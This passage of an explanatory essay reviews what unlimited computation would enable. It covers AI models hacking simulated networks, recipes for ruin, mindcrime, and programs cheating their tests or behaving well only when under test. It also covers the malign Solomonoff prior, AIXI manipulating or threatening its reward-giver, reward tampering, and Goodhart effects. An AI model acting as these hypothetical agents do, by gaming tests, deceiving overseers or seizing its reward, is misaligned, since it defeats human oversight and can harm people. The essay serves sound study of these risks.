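Without human help during the runs, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. No model had finished the institute's easier 32-step network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that this network would take a person 20 hours.

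The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder who was active for 15 hours. Real products can also be harder to break. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that when GPT-6 Astra was tested on finding new flaws in real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

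Still, $168 is very little money, and a programmer with the laptop and the same model could do anything that a run at that price can do. The result is much weaker evidence of the upper limit. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor with less time and money, so the improvement came from a better model, not from more computation per attack. The attack also depended on a live connection, and an agent confined to the laptop could exchange only about 920 messages with the network in 15.4 hours. The programmer would therefore probably do better to run the agent on an ordinary computer and save the laptop for hard subproblems.

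### How much would faster thinking help?

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines what people could do with nearly unlimited time to think. Two people can spend a year in the chamber, which comes from a Japanese cartoon, while only a day passes outside. Nothing can enter or leave during that year. Gwern found surprisingly few uses for it. A researcher whose hard drive failed might have to wait most of a year for a new one, and nobody could run a clinical trial inside. Stock-market research would work better, since an investor could bring all the necessary records and come out a year ahead of competitors.

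Gwern explains the limit with Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even if thinking takes no time, the speedup is only 1 / (1 − p). A ten-year project with eight years of calculation and two years of experiments would still take two years.

An AI on a normal computer avoids most of the chamber's disadvantages. It doesn't age, and it can use the internet while it works, switch tasks when it has to wait, and rely on power stations and chip factories outside. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of very fast minds are unknowingly picturing one locked in the chamber. Yitz's laptop is somewhere in between, because it is sealed while it runs, but only for a minute. Its owner could forge a signature almost at once, but would still have to wait for a chemical to arrive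 in the post.

Somebody who wanted a new physical weapon might try to simulate the experiments instead of running them. With real computers, that is difficult even for simple materials. One standard problem is to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. Like chemists, physicists have to use approximations. The faster ones are often wrong by a factor of two or more. A much more accurate method might take two hours for a small crystal but 19,000 years for a system of 10,000 electrons, and its answer for diamond, one of the simplest materials, is still about 8% off.

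Some sceptics argue from such examples that an AI could not design an advanced weapon by calculation alone. They mainly object to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs microscopic machines and gets unsuspecting people to assemble the first ones. For the design to work the first time, every step would need accurate predictions about proteins, machines, human bodies and the people doing the work. Otherwise the AI would need trials, and each trial takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

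The usual reply is to cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the folded shapes of proteins. The exact physics of folding is hopelessly complicated too, but AlphaFold learned from known structures and easily beat the methods people had designed. The sceptics answer that success on one hard problem doesn't guarantee success on another, and that usually accurate predictions may not be good enough for a machine with many parts. These seem fair points about real AI, but they give no reason to think today's approximations are close to the best possible.

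This objection is much weaker against the programmer, because the laptop needs no approximations. Missing information would still limit them. A simulation of a human body needs a description of that body, and no calculation will reveal the name of a stranger's first cat, even if that name is an important password. But an attacker may be able to reach the same goal without the missing information, for example by finding a flaw in the software that checks the password.

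Mistakes in the simulator would also hinder the programmer. Hobson points out that human engineers try to stay in the region where a simulation is accurate, while an AI trained in one looks for designs that break it. The laptop would search far more thoroughly than any such AI. If the simulator had a bug that let machines produce free energy, the search would probably return one that relied on it, and the programmer might find out only after building the machine. So the programmer would still need to test any weapon designed on the laptop, and would also need materials, equipment and perhaps assistants, who could go to the police.

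A simulator good enough for weapons would be just as good for batteries and medicines. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that dangerous techniques are often useful too, so nobody can reliably separate "the lions from the lambs".

### Could one person destroy civilisation?

The need for rare materials or many helpers will stop protecting people if a terrible weapon can be made without either. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, states have no reliable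 way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can easily make a nuclear bomb. Nielsen notes that little of the difficulty in our own world comes from the energy involved. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The design is also only part of the difficulty. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought that a crude bomb was alarmingly simple, given the right material. A programmer whose laptop could produce any design would still need that material, which is hard to make and which governments control closely.

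The danger is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple, cheap instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some eventually, but admits that this view rests partly on a scientist's intuition about how much about nature remains undiscovered. The opposing view, which he calls the friendly world hypothesis, is that such recipes are extremely unlikely ever to appear.

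Whether a recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. A pathogen that would devastate one population might be harmless to another that is already immune, and an attack that works today might fail after someone invents a defence. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, covered in grains of magnesium under a thin protective coating. Fires would be unknown there, and its inhabitants would have no reason to fear them. Yet once they understood enough chemistry, any one of them might be able to start a fire that spread across the planet. (Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

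One argument that catastrophes are not easy to cause is that any easy one would already have happened naturally. If ordinary water could turn into a form that froze the oceans, for instance, it would presumably have done so by chance in billions of years. Nielsen replies that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas somebody who understands the subject can search in the right places. He adds in a footnote that most possible technologies will probably never be discovered, because there are far too many arrangements for any realistic computer to search.

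Unlimited computation would remove that protection. If a recipe for ruin followed from known physics, the laptop could find it, given a good enough simulator and a specification of what to look for. Missing details would matter less than in most designs, because a recipe that many people could follow has to work with ordinary materials in ordinary places. But if no recipe exists, computation cannot create one. The most harm the programmer could do alone therefore depends on whether a recipe exists, which nobody knows. Without one, the programmer would have to work through computers, money and other people, as Karnofsky's agents would. That could still end in catastrophe, but it would take longer and give others more chances to interfere.

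Bostrom's remedy is much stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Nielsen thinks surveillance on that scale might not be worth it, and asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic preparations while protecting liberty. Either system would work only if the preparations were visible. The laptop's search would look like somebody typing at home, so the police would have to watch for what came next, such as an order for unusual equipment. If the recipe needed only things from an ordinary shop, they might see nothing suspicious.

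## What harm can arise inside a very large computation?

A programmer who means no harm could still cause some just by running a large enough search. *Computation Hazards* (Altair, 2012) defines a computation hazard as a large harm that may arise merely from a vast amount of computation. Suppose the programmer searches for a program that predicts what shoppers will buy. One candidate program might model shoppers so closely that the models can suffer, and the search would run that program whether or not it was chosen.

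Altair divides the worrying computations into two groups. Some, such as program search and Solomonoff induction, run nearly every algorithm, including the harmful ones. Others run far fewer algorithms but are especially likely to include harmful ones. For instance, detailed models of people would help a system answer questions about them.

### Would brute force ever reach a mind?

Altair suggested that even a program that tries every strategy for a game might end up simulating minds, if the rules are rich enough to encode any computation. A commenter on Altair's post, who had written game-playing programs, replied that any computer built from the pieces on a standard chess or Go board would be trivial. The commenter also argued that brute force is no danger in practice, because no physical computer could run enough programs for long enough to reach anything sentient. Altair conceded that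 running most algorithms is unrealistic, and said the idea was included mostly for philosophical interest.

The objection depends on how short a program with minds in it could be, and how long it would have to run. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) roughly estimates the length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In a suitable programming language, the rules contain about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take another 8 bytes, and that a complete program, including an instruction for reading out data, might take about 16. The plausible range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

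There are about 3 × 10^38 16-byte programs. All the world's computers together, at 10^22 operations a second, would take about a billion years to run one step of each, and evolution takes a great many steps. The commenter therefore seems right about real hardware, but the laptop has no such limit. A search through all programs up to 100 megabytes includes every program in Xu's range and runs each for as many steps as the programmer allows. If a short program can produce minds, a long enough search will produce them.

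### People inside the predictions

Minds could also appear without brute force. Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), describes how this could happen to an AI that tries to predict the people around it:

1. The AI looks for the model that best predicts what people say and do.
2. The best model may copy the processes that cause the behaviour. Astronomers, similarly, could predict the planets very accurately only once they modelled how the planets pull on one another from moment to moment.
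3. People say that they are conscious. A model that predicts this for the right reasons may be conscious too.
4. The AI tries a huge number of models and deletes the ones that predict badly.

If the models are people, step 4 kills them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime". Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, notes that the victims could far outnumber the people alive today, because an AI might consider many possible versions of each person. An AI might model people even when its task isn't about psychology. For example, it might model the writer of a toaster oven's instructions so that it can follow them.

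Yudkowsky proposed testing each program before it runs. The test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know". It may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Its designer therefore doesn't need a full theory of consciousness, only a reliable way to recognise some programs that lack it. A test that always returned "Don't know" would be safe, but the programmer could never run anything. Yudkowsky admitted he had no test that was both safe and useful.

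Arbital gives some reasons why such a test is hard to write. The test can't approve every model of gravity, for example, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could act as a computer and run a person. If the test blocks the obvious ways to model people, a search for accurate predictions will tend to find ways it doesn't block. Bogdan Butnaru added in a comment that a complicated test might itself create a person while examining a program.

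Unlimited computation helps surprisingly little here. The laptop could trace everything a program does in its allotted steps, but if the program contains a mind, tracing it step by step is the same as running that mind. The programmer could ask what philosophers would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, but the obvious way to find out is to simulate the philosophers, which would also mean running minds.

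Cruder precautions would prevent more harm. The programmer could run the shortest programs first and stop at the first one that passes, which avoids running nearly all of the longer ones. The programmer could also cap the number of steps each program runs. If a human-like mind needs 10^14 operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed for human-level AI, a cap of 10^12 steps would end its life within a hundredth of a second. But the search could still create an enormous number of these short lives, and the cap would rule out slow programs that the programmer might want.

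### Would a simulated mind suffer?

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends a similar view and notes that Searle did not rule out conscious machines. He thought consciousness depends on the physical process inside the machine, so the right program on the wrong hardware would feel nothing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) partly agrees. It argues that a film of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a table that lists a brain's responses, but that a machine whose parts affect one another in the way that matters in a brain could be conscious, even if we call it a simulation.

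Searle's view gives no verdict on Yitz's laptop, because nobody knows what physical process runs the programs in its bubble universe.

Experts also disagree widely about whether machines they can inspect are conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. In its illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. Even the low end would be worrying for a search that might contain trillions of minds.

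Other critics accept that simulated people have experiences, but deny that running the simulation makes anything worse. A commenter on Altair's post compared a simulation to a window. If every possible world already exists, the programmer only looks at the suffering, and closing the window would not help anyone. Another commenter argued that what happens to a simulated person follows mathematically from the program and its input, whether or not anybody runs it. But if our own world is one of the possible worlds, its suffering exists in the same sense, so the same reasoning would seem to excuse ordinary cruelty.

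*Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses a more modest view, that running the same life a second time adds nothing of value. By the same logic, repeating a miserable life would add no harm. That could matter for program search, because a great many long programs do exactly what a shorter one does. But the first run of each distinct life would still count.

It is also hard to say when two lives count as one. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes ten groups of 100 identical simulated gamblers, with each group betting on a different horse. If identical gamblers count as one person, there are ten people, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of winning. After the race, the computer changes a tiny detail in each of the 100 winning simulations, so that no two are identical. By the same counting rule, there are now 100 winners and nine losers, so each gambler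 should be 92% confident of having won. A change that none of the gamblers notice should not have that effect, which is a reason to count the copies separately.

### Programs that cheat their tests

Even if nobody suffers during the search, the winning program may not do its job. Program search favours short programs, and cheating on the tests may take less code than solving the problem. If the candidate programs share memory with the program that tests them, a candidate could pass by copying the stored answers or changing its own score, without learning to do anything useful. The longest reply to Yitz's story warns that languages such as Python and C allow this.

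A search through every program of a given length is certain to find such a flaw, which a human programmer might work for years without noticing. The evolved circuit that worked as a radio receiver was a mild example of the same problem.

The reply suggests a stricter language, such as Haskell, that gives programs fewer ways to interfere with the machine around them. But if the software that runs Haskell has a bug, the search will find it too. The programmer could instead keep the answers outside the emulator that counts each candidate's steps. The emulator would then have to be free of bugs, though the laptop could search for a proof that it is.

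The simplest check is to run the winning program on new problems on a different computer. A program that copied the old answers will fail at once. This makes cheating one of the easier hazards to deal with, unless the winning program contains an agent that behaves well whenever it might be under test.

Altair also worries that an agent inside a computation might try to break out. This is conceivable on an ordinary machine. A commenter recalled a demonstration in which patterns of lines on an old monitor produced signals that a nearby AM radio could play. The laptop's bubble universe is much better sealed, so only the text on the screen can get out, though that text can still do plenty of harm if people act on it.

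### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the programmer asks whether a bank will fail this month, and everybody will see the answer. If the answer is yes, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, but if it is no, they will stay calm and the bank will survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system designed only for accuracy could give either one. Whether the bank fails might depend on which answer the search happened to try first.

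Altair concludes that a very accurate predictor has some control over the people who use it. The control is small if the answer is a single word. But there might be thousands of different ten-page forecasts that would each come true if people read them, and they could lead to very different worlds. The programmer could build such a system by accident, by simulating how the world responds to every possible forecast and keeping one that comes true. The simulation would need a detailed description of the bank and its customers, and might also create simulated customers who suffer when the bank fails.

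One proposed solution is to ask the system what would have happened if nobody had asked it for a forecast. Altair sees two difficulties. The system may be unable to set aside the fact that somebody did ask, and the forecast may turn out to be wrong once people have read it. The second difficulty doesn't seem serious. A warning that the bank will fail if nobody acts is useful because people can then prevent the failure. The programmer can avoid the first difficulty in an explicit simulator by leaving the forecast out of the simulated world. With a black box that has learned from past data, it is much harder to know which question the system is answering.

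### Could a prediction method contain its own saboteurs?

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction is malign, meaning that agents inside the programs it weighs would manipulate its predictions. Xu's post sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Solomonoff induction penalises long programs but not slow ones. A short program that simulates an entire universe can therefore count for more than a long one that models a single room.
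2. Some universes with very simple laws produce intelligent life.
3. Some of the inhabitants work out their own physics and realise that somebody elsewhere may be using a program like their universe to make predictions.
4. They guess what data that person wants to predict, and arrange part of their universe to match it. Their program survives as others make mistakes, so its share of the total weight grows.
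5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change it to suit themselves.

The saboteurs' program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting point and a rule for reading out data. It needs no code for turning dishonest, because the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves. So an honest program isn't necessarily shorter just because it lacks such code.

They also have an advantage over the honest program. If the data come from a camera, an honest simulation of our universe needs a lot of code to specify which camera on which planet. The inhabitants can instead work out where people are likely to use Solomonoff induction for important decisions. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of between a million and a billion by concentrating on people whose version of the method favours their universe, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions.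 Together, these are equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) objects that the inhabitants couldn't carry out this plan. No ordinary program can run Solomonoff induction, so people inside a program can't simulate anybody who uses it. Although they can influence its predictions, they can't understand it well enough to benefit. They could simulate somebody who uses a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence that person's predictions, because practical methods favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow.

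A commenter replied that a rough understanding may be enough. For example, an expert who advises a government can guess how to win its trust without simulating the government.

Part of nostalgebraist's objection fails in the laptop case. The programmer is in no hurry and may well choose a version that doesn't penalise slow programs. An ordinary program could also, in principle, run a version with caps on length and running time, so the inhabitants could study it. They would have to find shortcuts, though, because running all of it means running every program up to the cap, which takes more steps than any one of those programs is allowed.

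In a more recent reply, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), a former sceptic now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, its data could have come from the middle of a star, so their arrival at a computer on an inhabited planet is a coincidence that needs explaining. One possible explanation is a universe whose inhabitants simulate decision-makers.

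Wyeth still doubts the plan would work. The other universe would need simple laws, life that evolves fairly quickly, huge computing resources and inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other universes. They might also have to coordinate with rivals with the same idea. Every time an important moment passes without interference, the theory that somebody is about to interfere becomes less likely. Wyeth guesses that the method probably isn't malign in practice.

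In the comments, one reader defended a capped version much like the one the laptop could run. Its total error over all time exceeds that of any efficient predictor within the caps by at most that predictor's length in bits. Another reader answered that saboteurs could save their errors for the moments that matter. The guarantee does leave room for this. Giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of error. The saboteurs may need only one such error, and the guarantee allows about 800,000 if the best honest predictor is a megabyte long.

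### A simpler version of the argument

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) leaves out most of the technical detail. In its example, humanity has an oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a dispute with aliens, people ask it whether their president will be happy in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating such important moments takes little computing power, so there may be millions of simulations for every real moment, and it is probably in one. It then guesses that the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's, and will show it a happy president only if it recommends giving in. So it predicts that giving in will make the president happy, and humanity surrenders.

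In this version, the simulators can live in a universe like ours and simply run a lot of simulations. They don't need to come from a universe with extremely simple laws, or to find and control the part of their universe that a program reads out. Nor does anybody need to run Solomonoff induction, which no computer can do. This version still assumes that the oracle can guess what the simulators want, and that people will act on a prediction without asking how the oracle reached it.

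Some readers objected that nobody could know what the simulators want, so any aim is as likely as its opposite. Matolcsi replied that all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what the simulators want and does it. But he agreed that ordinary training would not produce such an AI, and called the argument mostly a fun thought experiment. He thinks people could avoid the trap by weighing each possibility by how much is at stake. Surrender does far more harm in a real war than in a brief simulation, even if there are more simulations.

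Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Xu's post, takes the danger more seriously and also thinks it doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. She thinks it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and treats its own observations as what needs explaining. Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. Nobody in these discussions reports a real system that behaves this way, and a network with limited computation has little to spare for simulating other universes.

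The laptop has plenty of computing power, so the programmer should take more care. A low cap on the number of steps a program can run would help, because life takes a very long time to evolve and few programs would get that far. The cap would also rule out a faithful simulation of our own universe, as a commenter on Wyeth's post noted, though another replied that approximations are enough for most of science. The programmer would need a low cap on program length as well, since a 100-megabyte program could contain an agent from the first step that doesn't have to evolve.

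## What happens when an imperfect goal is optimised without limit?

A search can go wrong without saboteurs, because the programmer can rarely write down exactly what they want. They have to give the laptop a proxy, a measurable objective such as a test score or a sales figure. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The amount of harm depends on how the proxy differs from the real goal and on what the optimiser can do to raise the proxy. AIXI is the extreme case, because it will do anything that raises its reward.

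### A strong agent in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in a single line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The agent and the world take turns, in cycles numbered from 1 to m. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is just a number. The line is easiest to read from right to left:

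- Each q is a program that might be producing everything the agent sees. A program ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff induction.
- U is a machine that runs q on the agent's actions. A program counts only if its output matches every observation and reward so far, so the agent learns by discarding programs that got something wrong.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last cycle.
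- Each Σ before the brackets averages over what the world might do next, and each max picks the agent's best action at that point. This is like Shannon's chess search, with an uncertain world in place of the opponent.
- The arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

Suppose that two programs still fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. If the shorter program is correct, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. If the longer one is correct, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 10. The average reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one.

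The laptop could run only the capped version, but even a crude approximation on ordinary hardware learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

One line is enough for all these tasks because the task enters only through the reward. This is also why the line defines a dangerous agent. People matter to AIXI only as much as they affect the reward, so it would close a hospital if that raised the expected total reward by a millionth.

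Hutter imagined a robot with an AIXI brain and a human teacher who gives it rewards. He expected that it might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more. On Yitz's laptop, the programmer would be the teacher, and each minute would read the agent's next action, carry it out, then type in the result and a reward. A good predictor would soon learn that the reward depends on what the programmer types, and that a lie or a threat might raise it more easily than good work.

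### Seizing the reward

Hutter also asked whether AIXI would tamper with its own reward system, which he compared to taking drugs. In 2012 he thought it probably wouldn't, because an addict dies early and loses later rewards. Ten years later he helped to write a less reassuring answer. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that what people wanted was the sending of the reward itself. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box:

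1. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and gets it as a reward.
2. All its past rewards fit two theories. The reward could be the number on the box, or it could be the number the camera sees.
3. If both seem plausible, the agent can test them cheaply by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
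4. The reward matches the paper. The agent drops the first theory and sets out to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever.
5. It can never finish, because something might always damage the camera, such as an asteroid or a person. More energy makes the camera a little safer, so the agent competes with people for all the energy there is.

The agent makes no mistake in step 4, since its reward really was whatever the camera recorded. A cleverer agent would only find this out sooner. It also wouldn't help if the people who send the rewards behaved better, because every reward they send fits both theories.

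Step 5 needs stronger assumptions. The agent must be able to gain that much power and beat people who try to stop it. It must also plan far ahead, since an agent that cared only about the next hour would have little use for a fortress.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that theorists have discussed it at length but that demonstrations in real systems remain limited. It also distinguishes wireheading from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in a badly written objective. Closing the loopholes doesn't stop an agent that can change the measurement. To stop such an agent, designers need to ensure that it can never control its reward signal. *Reward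 Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) looks for changes to the learning objective that would remove the incentive to try.

### Is AIXI a fair guide to real AI?

AIXI can't be built. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Every world AIXI considers is a program that a computer could run, but AIXI itself is not, so none of those worlds contains it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent of this type has to be larger than its environment. A real AI system is a small part of the world and runs on hardware that can catch fire. AIXI might never grasp that a fire in the computer room would stop it thinking, so it is a strange model of an agent that defends itself.

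AIXI may not be competent. Its starting weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how bad starting weights can ruin the agent. It could begin almost certain that it will never get reward again if it departs from one fixed routine. It would then follow that routine forever and never find out that it was wrong. A programmer who picked an unlucky language might end up with an agent that does nothing.

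*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, accepts much of this criticism. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine, and says the theory has not been the main driver of recent AI. But it also suggests that training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. Adding planning would bring the model closer to the full agent. Other theorists have extended AIXI so that it can reason about itself and other agents like it.

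The critics seem right that AIXI is a poor guide to what any particular system will do. But the argument about the camera needs only an agent that learns what its reward depends on, can interfere with it, and plans far ahead. A capped version on the laptop might meet all three conditions.

### When the score is value plus error

Suppose now that the optimiser can't tamper with its score, and that the score is right on average but noisy. The programmer is searching for a water filter design. Each design has a true value V, and a simulator gives it a score S, which is V plus an error X. V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points for V and 4 for X. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5.

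How much of a winning score is real? The probability of a value v together with an error x is proportional to exp(−v²/18 − x²/32). Among all the pairs that add up to a given score t, the likeliest is the one that makes v²/18 + x²/32 as small as possible. That happens when v/9 = x/16, so the value makes up 9/25 of the score and the error 16/25. With normal distributions, the likeliest value is also the expected one, which gives the general rule:

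expected V = t × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

A design that scores 25 therefore has an expected true value of 9. Designs that get all 25 points from error are about 1,100 times rarer than designs that get 9 from value and 16 from error. Very large errors are so rare that a design with a high score nearly always has some real value too.

| Designs searched | Best score | Expected true value | Expected error |
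|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 1 million | 24.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| 10^240,000,000 | about 166,000 | about 60,000 | about 106,000 |

The last row represents a search as large as one through all programs up to 100 megabytes. No real quantity follows a bell curve that far out, but every row shows the same pattern. The winner is worse than its score suggests, by a constant proportion, and a bigger search still finds a better filter.

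### When large errors are less rare

The result changes completely if large errors are more common. If the values stay the same but one design in every x² has an error above x points, at least for large x, then one design in 10,000 has an error above 100, and one in a million has an error above 1,000.

Nearly every design that scores over 100 is an ordinary filter with a huge error. A true value of 100 is more than 33 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 10^243 designs. Even a true value of 9 or more occurs only once in about 740 designs, and a value of 9 barely helps a design score over 100, because an error above 91 is only 1.2 times as common as an error above 100. The expected true value is about 1.0 among designs that score over 20, 0.2 among those over 100, and 0.02 among those over 1,000.

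*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. It assumes that value and error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail, and that the value has a sufficiently lighter one. (Roughly, a tail is heavy if the probability of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential.) As the required score rises, the expected true value falls back to the average over all designs, as if there had been no search. The paper also proves that if the error instead has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

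When a search is unlimited, the size of the worst errors matters more than the size of typical ones. A search through a thousand designs would probably miss a rare bug in the simulator, but an unlimited search would find the design that exploits it best. Past some point, a larger search makes the result worse, and the programmer gets no warning because the score keeps rising.

A result no better than average may still be catastrophic, because the average may itself be terrible. A co-author of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that led to the paper, made this point to a reader who objected that such a result only puts people back where they started. For a very capable system, a random choice might mean putting the world irreversibly into a random state. The average 100-megabyte program is gibberish, which is harmless on a spare computer but not on one that controls a power station.

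A more serious objection is that value and error are rarely independent. As another reader pointed out, smiling faces are normally a good sign that people are happy. In a world full of artificial smiling faces, they would tell us nothing. Kwa and colleagues agree that real cases seem to break the assumption, and give an example in which light tails don't help. Suppose that the score is exactly right for very good and very bad designs, and noisy only for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then come from mediocre designs with lucky errors, since the good ones get no luck. However hard the programmer selects, the expected true value never gets more than about one standard deviation above average. (The paper puts the limit at the average itself, but it works out at one standard deviation.)

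### What have people measured?

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they will like. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a reward model. They used one reward model to stand in for people's real preferences and trained others to imitate it. Optimising against the imitations at first raised the score given by the original, then lowered it. According to one of the forum post's authors, this happened at the same relative rate whether they trained the language model further or picked the highest-scoring of many answers, which is closer to what the laptop would do.

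Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a language model. The results mostly looked light-tailed. By their theorem, more optimisation should then be safe if the errors are independent of the true quality. They think Gao's team saw a decline anyway because the errors were not independent. They also could not rule out rare, extreme errors, since there are more than 10^2,000 possible strings, all of which the laptop could score.

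In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw published a proof that the gap between proxy and true reward stays bounded under two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over some familiar range of behaviour, and the optimised system must not do anything vastly more often than it occurs in that familiar behaviour. An unlimited search breaks the second condition because it picks one result that ordinary behaviour would almost never produce.

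### When the goal leaves something out

So far the proxy has measured the right thing badly. It may also leave out some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- more of any attribute is always better for the person;
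- more of any attribute always uses up some of a limited, shared resource;
- the robot pushes its own goal as high as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles down, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something in its goal, so it would not have finished optimising.

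Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. If none of the four can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

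The loss is modest there because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where things can get much worse. It also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. Optimising any incomplete goal then eventually makes the person's situation worse than any level they name, whichever attributes they leave out and whichever algorithm the robot uses.

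The argument depends on the shared resource, because without it the robot would gain nothing by reducing the attributes it ignores. One critic calls the assumption of a shared resource clearly untrue of the real world, where improving one thing people value often improves another. A similar objection is that engineers who optimise a car for speed, efficiency and durability but forget to mention aerodynamics still won't get a car shaped like a brick, because speed and efficiency depend on its shape.

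A car optimised only for aerodynamics might have no legroom. An optimiser preserves attributes left out of its goal if they help achieve that goal and sacrifices them if they get in the way. A weak optimiser may also find many changes that improve everything at once. An unlimited search uses all of those up, and any further gain must then make something else worse.

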